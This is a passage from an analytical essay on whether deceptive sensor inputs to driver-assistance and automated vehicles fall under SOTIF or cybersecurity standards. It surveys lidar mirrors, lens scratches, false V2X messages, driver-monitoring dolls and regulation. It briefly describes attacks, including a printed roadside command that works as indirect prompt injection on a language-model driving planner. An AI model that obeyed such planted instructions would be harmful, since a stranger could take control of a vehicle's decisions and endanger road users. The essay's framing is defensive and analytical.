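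Mirror attacks look similar, but the errors they cause fall under SOTIF. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary mirrors to deceive a lidar cheaply, without transmitting anything. The mirror redirects the sensor's own pulses, so the lidar reports objects that are not there or misses ones that are. *MirrorDrift* (2026) uses moving mirrors to attack the software that works out a vehicle's position by matching successive lidar scans. It notes that earlier work had reported false points from reflective surfaces but treated them as incidental effects of the environment. A glass building or a polished tanker could produce such points, so a SOTIF team should expect them, even when someone has placed a mirror deliberately.

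Satellite positioning is the clearest case for cybersecurity in this group. The signals have a published format, so the receiver counts as an interface even in the strict engineering sense, and a counterfeit signal is a forged message. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri say that researchers have studied false satellite signals and attacks on radar and lidar extensively, and that industry practice for detecting and limiting them is relatively mature. By contrast, they see a new class of weaknesses in camera-based systems. Radar and ultrasonic parking sensors, like lidar, rely on echoes, so counterfeit echoes belong in the same category as false lidar pulses.

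The SOTIF team still handles natural errors. Tall buildings reflect satellite signals and tunnels block them, and the car has to cope with a wrong position whatever the cause.

### Tape, lenses and scratches on the sensor

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a "perspective-shift attack" on lidar and camera sensors. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, explains that the attacker has to put a particular kind of tape over the sensor. He adds that both sensors are accessible from outside the car and that few owners would notice the tape. His post gives no measurements, so it shows only that the method exists.

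*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the housing by examining a small scratch on a camera lens or its protective cover. When a bright, compact light such as a headlight shines through the scratch, a streak appears in the image. The streak disturbs the learned cues that software uses to estimate distance from a single camera, such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the ground. If the light comes from the vehicle ahead, the streak moves with that vehicle.

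He and colleagues tuned simulated scratches against research models and a public set of driving images. The models judged target vehicles to be up to 32% closer or 36% farther away than they did without the scratches. The researchers then tested real scratched covers made of acrylic and glass and found distance errors well above normal variation. They studied the perception error, not how a vehicle would respond to it, and did not test a production car.

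An earlier study, *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024), used extra concave or convex lenses on the camera to change the distances it perceived. An added lens is clearly deliberate, whereas a scratch looks like ordinary wear. The scratch also has no effect until a suitable light hits it, so checking the camera image in daylight might reveal no problem.

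The third question has a clear answer in all these cases because the attacker has altered part of the vehicle. A lens is not electronic, but it is part of a camera that belongs to the item, so tampering with it can count as "compromise" even if mere deception does not. The tampering therefore fits better under cybersecurity than under ISO 21448, which does not count it as misuse.

Scratches, dirt and stray stickers can also occur by accident, so the SOTIF team still has to decide how the car should behave with a degraded view. Functional safety engineers might treat a badly scratched lens as damaged hardware and therefore their responsibility. A driver looking through the windscreen is not fooled, because only the camera's view is affected.

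A taped sign can mislead every vulnerable car that passes, while a scratched lens misleads only one car, until the lens is replaced. He and colleagues assume that the attacker has unattended access to the car while it is parked or being serviced, and knows roughly which camera it has. Those conditions would suit someone targeting a particular victim better than a vandal.

### False messages

A car can warn the vehicles behind it by radio that it is braking hard. The warning is most useful when the braking is out of sight, so the driver who receives it often can't check it. In the USENIX programme, Ka and colleagues of Purdue University describe the risk that a compromised vehicle with valid credentials sends false warnings and makes others brake for no reason. The receiving car's identity check doesn't prevent this, even though it works as designed.

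The MIRAGE detector activates only when a braking warning arrives, then checks whether the reported vehicle moves as a braking vehicle would. In simulation it caught 88.3% of the attacks, with false alarms in 0.9% of cases, and reduced the average severity of the unnecessary braking by 75%. A check like this would also catch a wrong message from a car with a faulty sensor.

In some experimental systems, vehicles share processed sensor data as well as warnings, so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. This is called cooperative perception. *From Threat to Trust* describes an attack on the algorithms that combine this data. By changing the shared data by less than 1%, the attack removed objects from the victim vehicle's detections with 99% success. The paper also proposes a defence that gives less weight to untrustworthy data and stops 94.93% of the attacks aimed at particular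 objects. These results are for research algorithms, not cars on sale.

As with speed limits sent by roadside equipment, the wrong content concerns the SOTIF team and the break-in concerns cybersecurity. Cybersecurity should take the lead, because the attacker breaks into another vehicle or steals its credentials before using a designed interface. False traffic data is an exception. Tavori and colleagues, also in the USENIX programme, describe attackers who invent "ghost" cars by feeding false positions to a navigation service. The service then sends genuine messages about traffic jams that don't exist. Nobody has attacked the vehicle or forged a message to it, and the usual result is a bad route rather than a crash.

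### Which process fits each attack best

The table lists the process that should lead for each kind of attack. "Narrowly" means a reasonable engineer could choose the other process.

| Attack | Case for SOTIF | Case for cybersecurity | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape, graffiti or stripes in the scene | Wear and chance cause the same errors | Someone can exploit the error on purpose | SOTIF |
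| Tuned sticker or patch | The error is in a perception model that the SOTIF team already tests | It has no natural counterpart, so the attacker's effort matters more than any natural rate | SOTIF, narrowly |
| Printed command | Roadsides are full of words that are not meant for the car | An outsider's words become an instruction to the driving system | Cybersecurity, narrowly |
| Reflected sunlight or shadow | Windows and trees do the same | Someone can aim a mirror | SOTIF |
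| Projected or displayed image | Posters and screens also show signs and people | The attacker picks the moment and leaves no trace | SOTIF, narrowly |
| Infrared or flickering light | A missing filter is a limit of the sensor | The attacker uses light that the camera detects and people can't | Cybersecurity, narrowly |
| Mirror in front of a lidar | Glass and polished metal cause the same errors | Someone can place or move the mirror | SOTIF |
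| Counterfeit lidar, radar, ultrasonic or satellite signal | Reflections and interference cause some similar errors | The attacker transmits to the vehicle's own receiver | Cybersecurity |
| Tape, lens or scratch on the sensor | Dirt and wear also degrade the view | The attacker alters part of the vehicle | Cybersecurity, with ordinary wear left to SOTIF |
| False message | Honest senders can also be wrong | The attacker uses a designed interface and usually a stolen identity | Cybersecurity |

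The tuned sticker still belongs under SOTIF, mainly because defending against it can make ordinary driving worse. Chen and colleagues tried randomly resizing and padding images before openpilot's model received them. Under the strongest attack, this cut the average error within 20 metres from 34.45 to 5.04 metres. Beyond 40 metres it increased the error, even when the only disturbance was mild random noise. In that noise-only case, it raised the error between 60 and 80 metres from 0.14 to about 24 metres. A security team that judged the defence only by its effect on nearby attacks might recommend it. Somebody has to weigh that benefit against the damage to normal performance, which is the purpose of SOTIF methods.

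The same argument applies to projected images, but it is harder to apply when the image would also fool a human driver. Many drivers would brake for a lifelike figure of a child projected onto the road, and a car that brakes too has done what we would want. If the image fools people and cars equally, the car has no special shortcoming and the offence is against everyone on the road. With a stop sign on a billboard, however, people can see that the sign is part of the billboard. A car that stops for it is ignoring the surroundings, and an innocent advertisement can expose the same shortcoming, as happened with Andy Weedman's Tesla.

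A very brief projected image has a weaker natural counterpart, although digital billboards do change pictures quickly. The obvious remedy is to make the car observe an object for longer before reacting, but it would then also react later to a real pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. Shimizu and colleagues met a similar trade-off in their radar simulations. An attack feasibility rating doesn't help decide how long the car should wait, whereas the SOTIF process directly covers the harm from braking too late and from braking for nothing. That is the main reason for putting projected images under SOTIF, though a TARA would still help to show how easily someone could stage them.

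The printed command is the hardest attack in the table to classify. It resembles the taped sign in most respects. The attacker does not tamper with the vehicle, ordinary signs could have a similar effect by accident, and a human driver would not obey the command. Someone following the narrow reading of ISO 21448 could assign it to SOTIF on those grounds.

The tape makes the camera report a false speed limit, whereas the model reads the printed command correctly and then follows it, letting a stranger decide what the car does. The asset in the second case is the driving decision, and someone with no authority over the car has altered it, so this is a loss of integrity in the ordinary sense. A planner that follows instructions from anyone with a sign is also a much better example of a "vehicle security vulnerability" than a camera that misreads tape. Burbano and colleagues classify the printed-command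 attack as indirect prompt injection, a known security problem in which a language model follows instructions hidden in the material it processes.

However, a car can't ignore all the words it sees. Road workers put up "Road closed" and "Use other lane" signs, and a police officer may hold up a handwritten board after a crash. None of these carries a signature the car could verify, so deciding which words to obey takes an understanding of traffic as well as security. Burbano and colleagues suggest filters that recognise text in images or injected commands in the model's output, and training models to resist such commands. A filter that removed all text would stop the attack but also hide the "Road closed" sign. Even if the cybersecurity team leads on this hazard, the SOTIF team would have to test the chosen filter.

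## What if the deceiver is the driver, a prankster or a protester?

Most people known to have put tape on road signs or fired laser pulses at a lidar are researchers, but the drivers who deceive their own cars are ordinary customers, who can buy the equipment online. Their cars usually have a level 2 system, which steers, brakes and accelerates but relies on the driver to watch the road and correct its mistakes. The car checks that the driver is watching by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel, filming their head and eyes with a cabin camera, or both. Some drivers deceive these checks so they can look at a phone.

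### Weights, doll heads and photographs

An early product for this purpose was the Autopilot Buddy, a magnetic ring that clipped onto a Tesla's steering wheel. Autoblog (2018) reported that it cost $199 and added a little pressure and torque, which the car registered as a hand. On 19 June 2018 the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), announced a cease and desist letter to the seller. According to NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018), the company had ten days to certify that it had stopped selling the ring in the United States, because the product "disables an important safeguard".

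Similar products stayed on sale, and sellers adapted after Tesla added the cabin camera to its monitoring. Electrek's *Tesla’s self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026) describes miniature celebrity heads that Chinese owners mount near the mirror, facing the camera, and screens that display blinking eyes. One Model 3 owner reportedly drove for 30 minutes without an alert behind a head resembling the actor Dwayne Johnson, while eating sunflower seeds and filming. Gatollari's *Man Turns On Full Self-Driving In His Tesla* reports a cheaper method from July 2026, in which a Model Y driver put a photograph of himself looking at the road in front of the camera.

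These are the drivers' own accounts, and the sunflower seed story reached Electrek second-hand, so they don't show how reliably the tricks work, but they do suggest that the tricks are easy to try. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) reports that owners now openly post videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching television while Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a level 2 system despite its name, drives the car.

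### Misuse, abuse or an attack by the owner

ISO 21448 distinguishes direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse can make the car behave dangerously, as when a driver turns on a highway function in a city and the car doesn't react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse doesn't change the car's behaviour but makes its errors harder to control or their consequences worse. ISO gives the example of a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free assistant with known perception problems is driving. This is indirect misuse whether or not a monitoring system detects the sleep.

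In another ISO example, a highway assistant has two shortcomings. It can misperceive the road and send the car along a wrong path, and its driver-monitoring camera can fail to detect that the driver is inattentive. Someone can be hurt only if the driver is inattentive while one triggering condition activates the first shortcoming and another activates the second.

The doll's head fits this example almost exactly. Reading a phone is the indirect misuse, the doll is the condition that defeats the camera, and a stationary lorry might be the condition that defeats the road perception. ISO doesn't specify what misleads the camera in its example, so it could equally be sunglasses or poor light in the cabin.

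ISO 21448 excludes feature abuse, and a draft gave a false hand on the steering wheel as an example. The same draft scope clause, which GlobalSpec's *DSF/ISO/FDIS 21448* reproduces, included misuse that stops the driver from controlling the car, so the committee evidently distinguished neglecting the road from fooling the check for hands on the wheel.

Deliberateness alone can't separate feature abuse from indirect misuse. A driver who decides to watch a film deliberately and clearly breaks the instructions. If that were enough for feature abuse, indirect misuse would cover little more than accidentally falling asleep. A more workable distinction is that indirect misuse ignores a safeguard, while feature abuse defeats it. The doll, the photograph and the magnetic ring are then feature abuse.

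Even so, the exclusion covers the driver's action, and the camera's shortcoming may matter without that action. Sellers market the doll heads as "dashboard decorations", and some owner may well hang a toy from the mirror without thinking of the camera. If the camera mistakes the toy for an attentive driver and the real driver dozes off, this is ordinary indirect misuse. The SOTIF team therefore has a reason to design the camera system to distinguish plastic faces from live ones, even if the team ignores deliberate cheating. It has less reason to worry about the magnetic ring or the photograph, which are unlikely to be there by accident.

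Cybersecurity engineers are used to treating owners as adversaries, since owners usually initiate chip tuning. ISO/SAE 21434's definition of an attacker does not exclude the car's owner. Electrek reports that Tesla acted against more than 100,000 vehicles with hacked devices that enabled Full Self-Driving in countries that had not approved it. These cases fit the standard well, because the owner bypassed a restriction in the car's own software.

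A doll's head changes nothing in the car, so it raises the same problem as the taped sign. The asset would be the camera's finding that the driver is attentive, and integrity would have to mean that this finding is accurate. A team that accepts this would give the doll the highest risk value, because the owner has permanent access, needs no expertise and spends about $30, and a pedestrian could die. The driver's lack of malice makes no difference, because an attack in ISO/SAE 21434 requires deliberate action but not intent to harm.

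The doll fits all three categories. Feature abuse best describes the driver's conduct, SOTIF best describes the camera's error, and cybersecurity has the best method for judging how easily another owner could do the same.

### Whose system has the owner altered?

ISO does not count deliberate alterations of the system as misuse, but this rule is harder to apply to modified software when the car contains systems from more than one company.

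Comma.ai sells a device that owners can fit to more than 325 car models to run its openpilot driver assistance software. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation on 21 September 2026 after five crashes that killed three people and injured eleven. In one of them, in Louisiana in February, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that other developers had modified.

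Toyota can regard the whole device as an alteration of its car, while Comma.ai can regard the device as its product and FrogPilot as the alteration. A SOTIF team at either company could therefore exclude this crash for a reason that the other company could not use.

It isn't clear that the modification caused the crash. Infobae notes that Comma.ai's website warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its cruise control, a known performance insufficiency of the official software. NHTSA has not yet established which hardware and software were active in each crash. But it is investigating the company that supplied the original software, even though someone may have modified it.

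### What the Tesla recall covered

NHTSA had already treated inattentive drivers as a problem for the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes in which Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 14 people died. Investigators had enough data on 109 of these crashes to work out when an attentive driver would have seen the hazard, and in 59 that was at least five seconds before impact.

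These drivers had met Tesla's own monitoring criteria. The agency attributed the crashes to the system's design, which it called an industry outlier for combining weak driver monitoring with permissive operation. The agency selected these crashes for investigation, so they can't be used to estimate how often Autopilot crashes. But they show that inattentive drivers could pass the monitoring, and nothing in the analysis suggests that they needed a magnetic ring to do so.

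Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 that covered two million vehicles, according to Teslarati. NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume* quotes Tesla's concession that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The Washington Times (2024) quotes the agency's conclusion that the gap between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Such misuse closely resembles what ISO 21448 calls indirect misuse, although NHTSA was applying American defect law, not the ISO standard.

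As the remedy, Tesla enlarged the warnings, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic controls off the highway, offered a simpler way to activate it, and suspended drivers from using it for a week if the car had repeatedly forced them out of it for inattention. The suspension only affects drivers whose inattention the monitoring detects, so a driver who manages to fool it with a doll's head would not be suspended.

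When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it opened a review of whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May, lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. The agency's test engineers also covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in how the sequence of warnings started. This was preliminary work on a recall, not a study of deception, but covering the lens is the simplest way to defeat a camera, and a badly placed sun visor might have the same effect.

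In March 2026, NHTSA raised its investigation of the newer system, Full Self-Driving, to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. This stage usually precedes a recall. The concerns include whether the system warns drivers adequately.

American practice has so far roughly distinguished between ignoring a safeguard and defeating it. The carmaker had to improve its monitoring for drivers who ignored the road, while the seller of the magnetic ring had to stop selling it. Tesla treats cheating as a breach of contract, and Gatollari quotes its warning that it may permanently disable the feature if drivers circumvent the safeguard.

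Electrek wants Tesla to do more, including checking that the face belongs to a living person and that the head and body move together. However, no monitoring can stop every determined owner, and stricter checks would also bother honest drivers, who by Gatollari's account already detest the existing ones. But a driver who tricks the monitoring also endangers pedestrians, who never agreed to that risk. A manufacturer can reasonably ignore a trick that requires an electronics workshop, but ignoring one that anybody can buy for $30 is much harder to defend.

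### Outsiders who need no technical skill

In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A pedestrian could also stop one by stepping in front of it, or perhaps by wearing a T-shirt printed with a stop sign.

Only the T-shirt is a misleading input in the strict sense. The cone is on the bonnet and the pedestrian is in the road, so a car that stops for either may have perceived everything correctly. The car is also cautious by design, so the protesters took advantage of a safety feature that worked. ISO 21448 uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a vehicle adopts to reduce risk when it can't complete a trip. For a taxi with no driver to remove a cone, that state is usually a standstill.

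Stranding the taxi does not seem enough to make the cone a denial-of-service attack, even though the taxi loses availability, one of the properties that ISO/SAE 21434 protects. A lorry parked across the street would also strand the taxi, and nobody would call that a cyberattack.

SOTIF covers some of these cases. A taxi stopped in a quiet street costs its operator money and annoys other drivers, but it injures nobody, so on its own this is not a SOTIF risk. It becomes one if the taxi stops on a level crossing, or brakes so hard that the car behind hits it. It is less clear whether SOTIF covers a passenger who can't leave because someone outside is threatening her. Her danger depends on the taxi not moving, but it comes mainly from the person outside, and under ISO 21448 a hazard has to come from the vehicle's behaviour.

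### Can a pedestrian misuse a car he isn't using?

Since 2022, ISO has listed foreseeable misuse "by other road participants" among the causes of hazardous events. The phrase is puzzling because misuse is a kind of use, and a pedestrian isn't using the taxi. All of ISO's examples of misuse involve people inside the vehicle. The example closest to a bystander is a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt during an automated drive.

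The phrase makes sense for a pedestrian who relies on the car's response. Someone who steps out because he knows the taxi will stop is using its collision avoidance to cross the road. Neither the manufacturer nor the taxi company, a "service provider" under the definition, intended that use. The protester with the cone also relies on the taxi's caution. A pedestrian who steps out because he was looking at his phone isn't using the taxi, so he is part of its surroundings.

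This interpretation makes sense of the new words, but it makes the category depend on what the pedestrian was thinking. The table applies the standard's definitions to four people wearing the same stop-sign T-shirt beside the same road. The last two columns each use one of the two main readings of ISO 21448's exclusion of "cybersecurity threats".

| Why they wear the T-shirt | Is it misuse? | If the exclusion covers every hostile act | If it covers only attacks on vehicle security vulnerabilities |
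|---|---|---|---|
| They like the design | No, they are part of the surroundings | SOTIF | SOTIF |
| They want to amuse their friends | Yes, if outsiders can misuse a car | Probably SOTIF | SOTIF |
| They are protesting against robotaxis | Yes, on the same condition | Unclear, because they are hostile to the taxi but not to people | SOTIF |
| They want the car behind to hit the taxi | No, because they intend harm | Cybersecurity | SOTIF |

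The camera records the same image in every row. Under the broad reading, a motive that neither the car nor its engineers can observe would determine which standard covers the misreading. An operator who reviewed the recording would see a man in a T-shirt and would have to interview him to know which team should receive the report. This is another reason to prefer the narrow reading, which avoids the problem as long as the misreading doesn't itself count as a security vulnerability.

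### Design work and blame

An engineering process assigns design work and leaves blame to the courts. Before the taxi goes on sale, the design team has to decide how it should treat a stop sign that is printed on cloth and moving at walking pace. That decision is the same for all four people, so the team doesn't need to know who they are. Motive matters to the police and the insurers, and it can also matter to a remote operator who looks through the stopped taxi's cameras and decides whether to wait, drive on or call for help.

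I find this reply convincing for the T-shirt, but it doesn't quite match the standard. ISO included intention in the definition of misuse and deliberateness in feature abuse, so a team following the text has to consider both.

The reply works better as advice on how to apply those definitions, which limit the manufacturer's responsibility for other people's conduct but do not change how the camera's error is classified.

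Motive also has some effect on the design, because it influences how often people will try a trick and whether they will try another when it stops working. As taxis become more cautious, pranksters might become more common, but careless pedestrians won't. Malice doesn't predict persistence well, though. Tesla drivers and their suppliers went from steering wheel weights to doll heads and screens with blinking eyes, and presumably none of them wanted to hurt anyone. The engineer needs to know whether people gain something by fooling the car, and the products on sale and the videos owners post are better evidence of that than anyone's intentions.

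## Have later standards or regulators settled the question?

Since 2018, ISO and several public authorities have written about misleading inputs, or something close to them, in other documents, but they haven't agreed on who should deal with the hazard. Public authorities that mention it mostly list it under cybersecurity, whereas ISO's specification on AI in cars treats it as a safety issue. ISO 21448 still excludes "cybersecurity threats".

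### Functional safety and the duty to communicate

Part 2 of the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, requires companies to maintain communication between functional safety, cybersecurity and other disciplines. An informative annex, "Guidance on potential interaction of functional safety with cybersecurity", suggests that security engineers could pass on threats for safety engineers to analyse as hazards, and that safety engineers could pass on hazards that help to identify threats.

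This helps when someone forges a message on the car's internal network, because the electronics then do something their designers did not intend. It helps much less with McAfee's taped sign, because a functional safety engineer will look for malfunctioning behaviour, and the Tesla had none in the sense of ISO 26262. The teams can also exchange information for years without either agreeing to fix the camera.

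### Automated driving

In December 2020 ISO published a technical report, ISO/TR 4804, called "Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems". Its successor, the technical specification ISO/TS 5083, came out in April 2025 under the title *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), which no longer mentions cybersecurity.

ISO shortened other parts of the document in the same way. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), a set of slides on the standards then in preparation, listed the draft's Annex B as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI". ISO published it as "Safety for artificial intelligence (AI)". According to Simkin, the draft outlined cybersecurity considerations "throughout all described steps", but in the published scope ISO says only that the document "outlines cybersecurity considerations".

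These changes are all in the same direction, but they may matter less than they seem to. ISO/SAE 21434 did not exist when ISO published the 2020 report, and once it did, the committee had a good reason not to promise to cover cybersecurity again. The specification still has a clause headed "Cybersecurity monitoring related to safety of ADSs" (automated driving systems). PlaxidityX's *New ISO/TS 5083 Safety Standard Highlights Linkage between Cybersecurity and Functional Safety* goes further, listing cybersecurity risk assessment among the activities that manufacturers must build into their safety processes. PlaxidityX sells automotive cybersecurity products, so it benefits if manufacturers believe this.

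If PlaxidityX is right, a safety team that follows ISO/TS 5083 would at least hear about a newly published trick with tape. But the specification covers only levels 3 and 4, where the system does the driving under defined conditions. It would not have applied to McAfee's Tesla, whose driver had to watch the road.

### AI in road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), seems most likely to settle the question. It covers unsafe behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". The value 85 that the camera passed to the cruise control is an output insufficiency, and ISO sets no condition on who or what caused it. Unlike ISO 21448, the published scope statement does not exclude cybersecurity threats.

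A team could therefore argue that ISO/PAS 8800 clearly covers the taped sign. But ISO describes the specification as a "tailoring or extension" of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI. It handles functional insufficiencies by extending the concepts of ISO 21448, so it might well inherit that standard's exclusions. ISO also lists the AI safety publications to which the specification relates, and the list does not include ISO/SAE 21434.

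The evidence on whether ISO/PAS 8800 treats adversarial inputs as a robustness matter, a security matter or both is indirect. The headings in an August 2024 draft favour robustness. They include "Robust learning" among the safety measures for training a model, near headings on data that differ from the training data, but none on attacks or cybersecurity (ISO, 2024). *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) reports that the specification counts robustness among the safety-related properties of an AI model and recommends robustness tests, redundancy and data augmentation. The paper defines a lack of robustness to include vulnerability to adversarial attacks, so on its account such attacks fall within the specification. The paper also dates the specification two years too early, so I would not rely on it for finer details.

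ISO/PAS 8800 probably treats adversarial inputs as a robustness matter, if it addresses them at all. Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, a trade article, claims that the specification covers cybersecurity and protects AI algorithms and communication systems from malicious attacks. The specification's headings do not support this, and communication systems would be an odd subject for a document about AI models.

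Specialists don't necessarily divide the work in the same way. In *The Interaction between “Artificial Intelligence” and “the Safety and Security*, Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) discuss stickers on road signs under security risks and ISO/PAS 8800 under safety standards. Two of them are safety and security engineers at the test company HORIBA MIRA, and the third works for its parent company. They observe that attackers no longer need direct access to a vehicle to influence it. A reader of the article would refer a sticker attack to the security team, even though the most detailed advice on making the model robust is in a safety document.

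### How the tape could enter an AI team's work

The robustness reading has a practical limit, because ISO states that "Hazard analysis and risk analysis are beyond the scope of this document" and leaves them to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/TS 5083. The team that trains the sign classifier therefore does not decide whether misreading a taped sign is dangerous. If the SOTIF team has excluded the tape as a cybersecurity threat, the classifier team may never receive a requirement about it.

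There are other ways in. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* lists what ISO recommends using to derive safety requirements for an AI system, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) includes three items that could bring in the tape:

- The definition of the input space, which describes the inputs the model has to handle. A team could include signs with part of a digit covered.
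- The safety-related properties of the AI system, including robustness. A team could require that small changes to a sign never alter the reading.
- Functional insufficiencies that the manufacturer finds in operation. McAfee's report to Mobileye would be an example.

None of these requires anyone to consider vandalism. That is an advantage for crude alterations but a drawback for tuned patches, because an input space that describes worn and dirty signs does not include a pattern optimised for one particular model.

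The AI team also needs target error rates for its component. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already derived these from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, and they argue that nobody has done so for level 3 systems. The calculation is even harder for altered signs because it requires a figure for how often people alter them.

### What the public authorities list

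In the United States, NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) advises manufacturers to consider sensor vulnerabilities and attempts to manipulate sensor signals. Its examples include "road sign modification," false satellite signals, jammed or spoofed lidar and radar, and blinded cameras. This places the taped sign under cybersecurity without any argument about assets or interfaces. However, the guidance is not binding, and NHTSA does not explain how to judge whether a camera resists altered signs well enough.

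UN Regulation No. 155 is binding where countries apply it, and Wooderson and colleagues note that cybersecurity is already part of type approval in the EU, Japan and South Korea. Annex 5 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including counterfeit satellite signals, radio messages reporting vehicles that don't exist, and interference with sensors. The list does not include road signs. The Regulation defines cybersecurity in terms of threats to electrical or electronic components, which raises the same doubt about the tape as ISO/SAE 21434 does. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an approval authority could still ask about signs.

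UN Regulation No. 157, for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's attention, treats operational safety and cyberattacks separately. One annex covers operational safety, which includes false or missed detections and disturbances from the surroundings in a system without faults. A separate paragraph requires that cyberattacks not impair the system, which manufacturers demonstrate by complying with Regulation No. 155. The manufacturer still has to decide whether a misread sign is an ordinary false detection, covered by the annex, or a cyberattack, covered by the paragraph. The UN has also discussed rules for AI in vehicles, but Wooderson and colleagues reported in August 2025 that the content and timing of those rules were unclear.

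The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes the most explicit choice, treating deliberately misleading inputs as a cybersecurity matter. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust against errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Its separate cybersecurity requirements list "adversarial examples or model evasion" among the AI-specific attacks that providers must address where appropriate. A faded sign is therefore a robustness problem, while a sign altered to fool the car is a cybersecurity problem. This split does less harm than one between two ISO standards, because the same provider is responsible for meeting both sets of requirements.

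But Article 15 does not apply directly to cars that need type approval. The Act instead obliges the European Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components under the vehicle approval regulation. Article 15 is therefore a strong indication of what future law will require of carmakers.

### Two descriptions of an adversarial example

European standards bodies are writing the technical detail for Article 15, and their wording matters for the boundary between safety and cybersecurity. The request for a standard on AI cybersecurity, as reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, describes data poisoning as a way to manipulate training data and adversarial examples as a way to manipulate a trained model. The description of adversarial examples is technically wrong, because a sticker on a sign, unlike poisoned training data, does not change the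 model.

The draft standard that followed, *prEN 18282*, corrects the error. It describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake", in nearly the same words as the Act. Under this description, a security engineer no longer has to find something in the car that had lost its integrity, which was the hardest step in the ISO/SAE 21434 argument. The engineer only has to show that someone designed an input to cause a mistake.

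A drawback of the word "designed" is that the label then depends on the person's intent, as with the stop sign on a T-shirt under the broad reading of ISO 21448. McAfee's strip of tape qualifies, but the same strip would not if a teenager who had never heard of cars that read signs had put it there to amuse human drivers.

### The revisions under way

ISO has begun revising most of the relevant documents, so its committees could now settle the boundary. DIN dates the start of the new ISO 21448 project to 14 October 2025. On 3 July 2026 the project moved to the study of a working draft, when experts can still change almost anything. The scope that ISO lists for this draft still excludes "cybersecurity threats" and feature abuse, in the same words as the 2022 edition. This is slightly better evidence that the exclusion will remain than the earlier catalogue entry was, because a draft now exists,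 but the committee may not have updated the listing.

The first part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* had reached a working draft by March 2026. ISO has also marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and a working group has drafted the second edition of ISO/TS 5083. The scope of that edition again includes only an outline of cybersecurity considerations.

ISO also lists ISO/SAE 21434 as under review. The clearest public account of its committee's recent work is a December 2025 talk, *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025), which described two planned additions to the standard. Neither directly addresses the boundary between safety of the intended functionality and cybersecurity. ISO/SAE TR 8477, a technical report, gives guidance on testing. ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a specification, covers two ideas that would affect how a team handles the tape if it accepted the tape as an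 attack.

A *cybersecurity assurance level* sets how thorough the engineering must be for a given security goal. Analysts determine it from the attack's impact and vector. Because the vector of a taped sign is hard to rate, two competent analysts could reach different levels for the same sign.

*Targeted attack feasibility* is more promising. It sets how difficult an attack should be once the manufacturer has added its protections, and customers can use it to tell suppliers how strong those protections must be. For example, a carmaker could require that raising the camera's reading take expert knowledge and several weeks of work. Unlike ISO 21448, this would give Mobileye's engineers a target that does not depend on how often people vandalise signs. Wooderson expected it to appear only in an informative annex, so nobody would have to use it.

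Three working groups share the subject. DIN assigns the revision of ISO 21448 to the functional safety group and ISO/PAS 8800 to the group on safety and AI, while a cybersecurity group run jointly with SAE is responsible for ISO/SAE 21434. All three belong to the same ISO subcommittee, so coordination should be feasible. But a group can't hand work to another by rewriting its own scope clause unless the other group agrees.

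### Where each document places the hazard

The table is in order of date. "Voluntary" documents can still bind a supplier through a contract.

| Document | Date | Where it places misleading inputs | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, second edition | 2018 | Nowhere; safety and cybersecurity teams have to communicate | Voluntary |
| ISO/TR 4804 | December 2020 | Safety and cybersecurity together, judging by its title | Voluntary, since replaced |
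| UN Regulation No. 155 | In force from January 2021 | Cybersecurity for counterfeit signals; no mention of road signs | Binding for type approval where countries apply it |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force from January 2021 | False detections under operational safety, cyberattacks under Regulation No. 155 | Binding for approval of the systems it covers |
| NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance | 2022 | Cybersecurity, with altered road signs named | Not binding |
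| EU AI Act, Article 15 | 2024 | Cybersecurity, with adversarial examples named | Binding law, but only indirect for type-approved cars |
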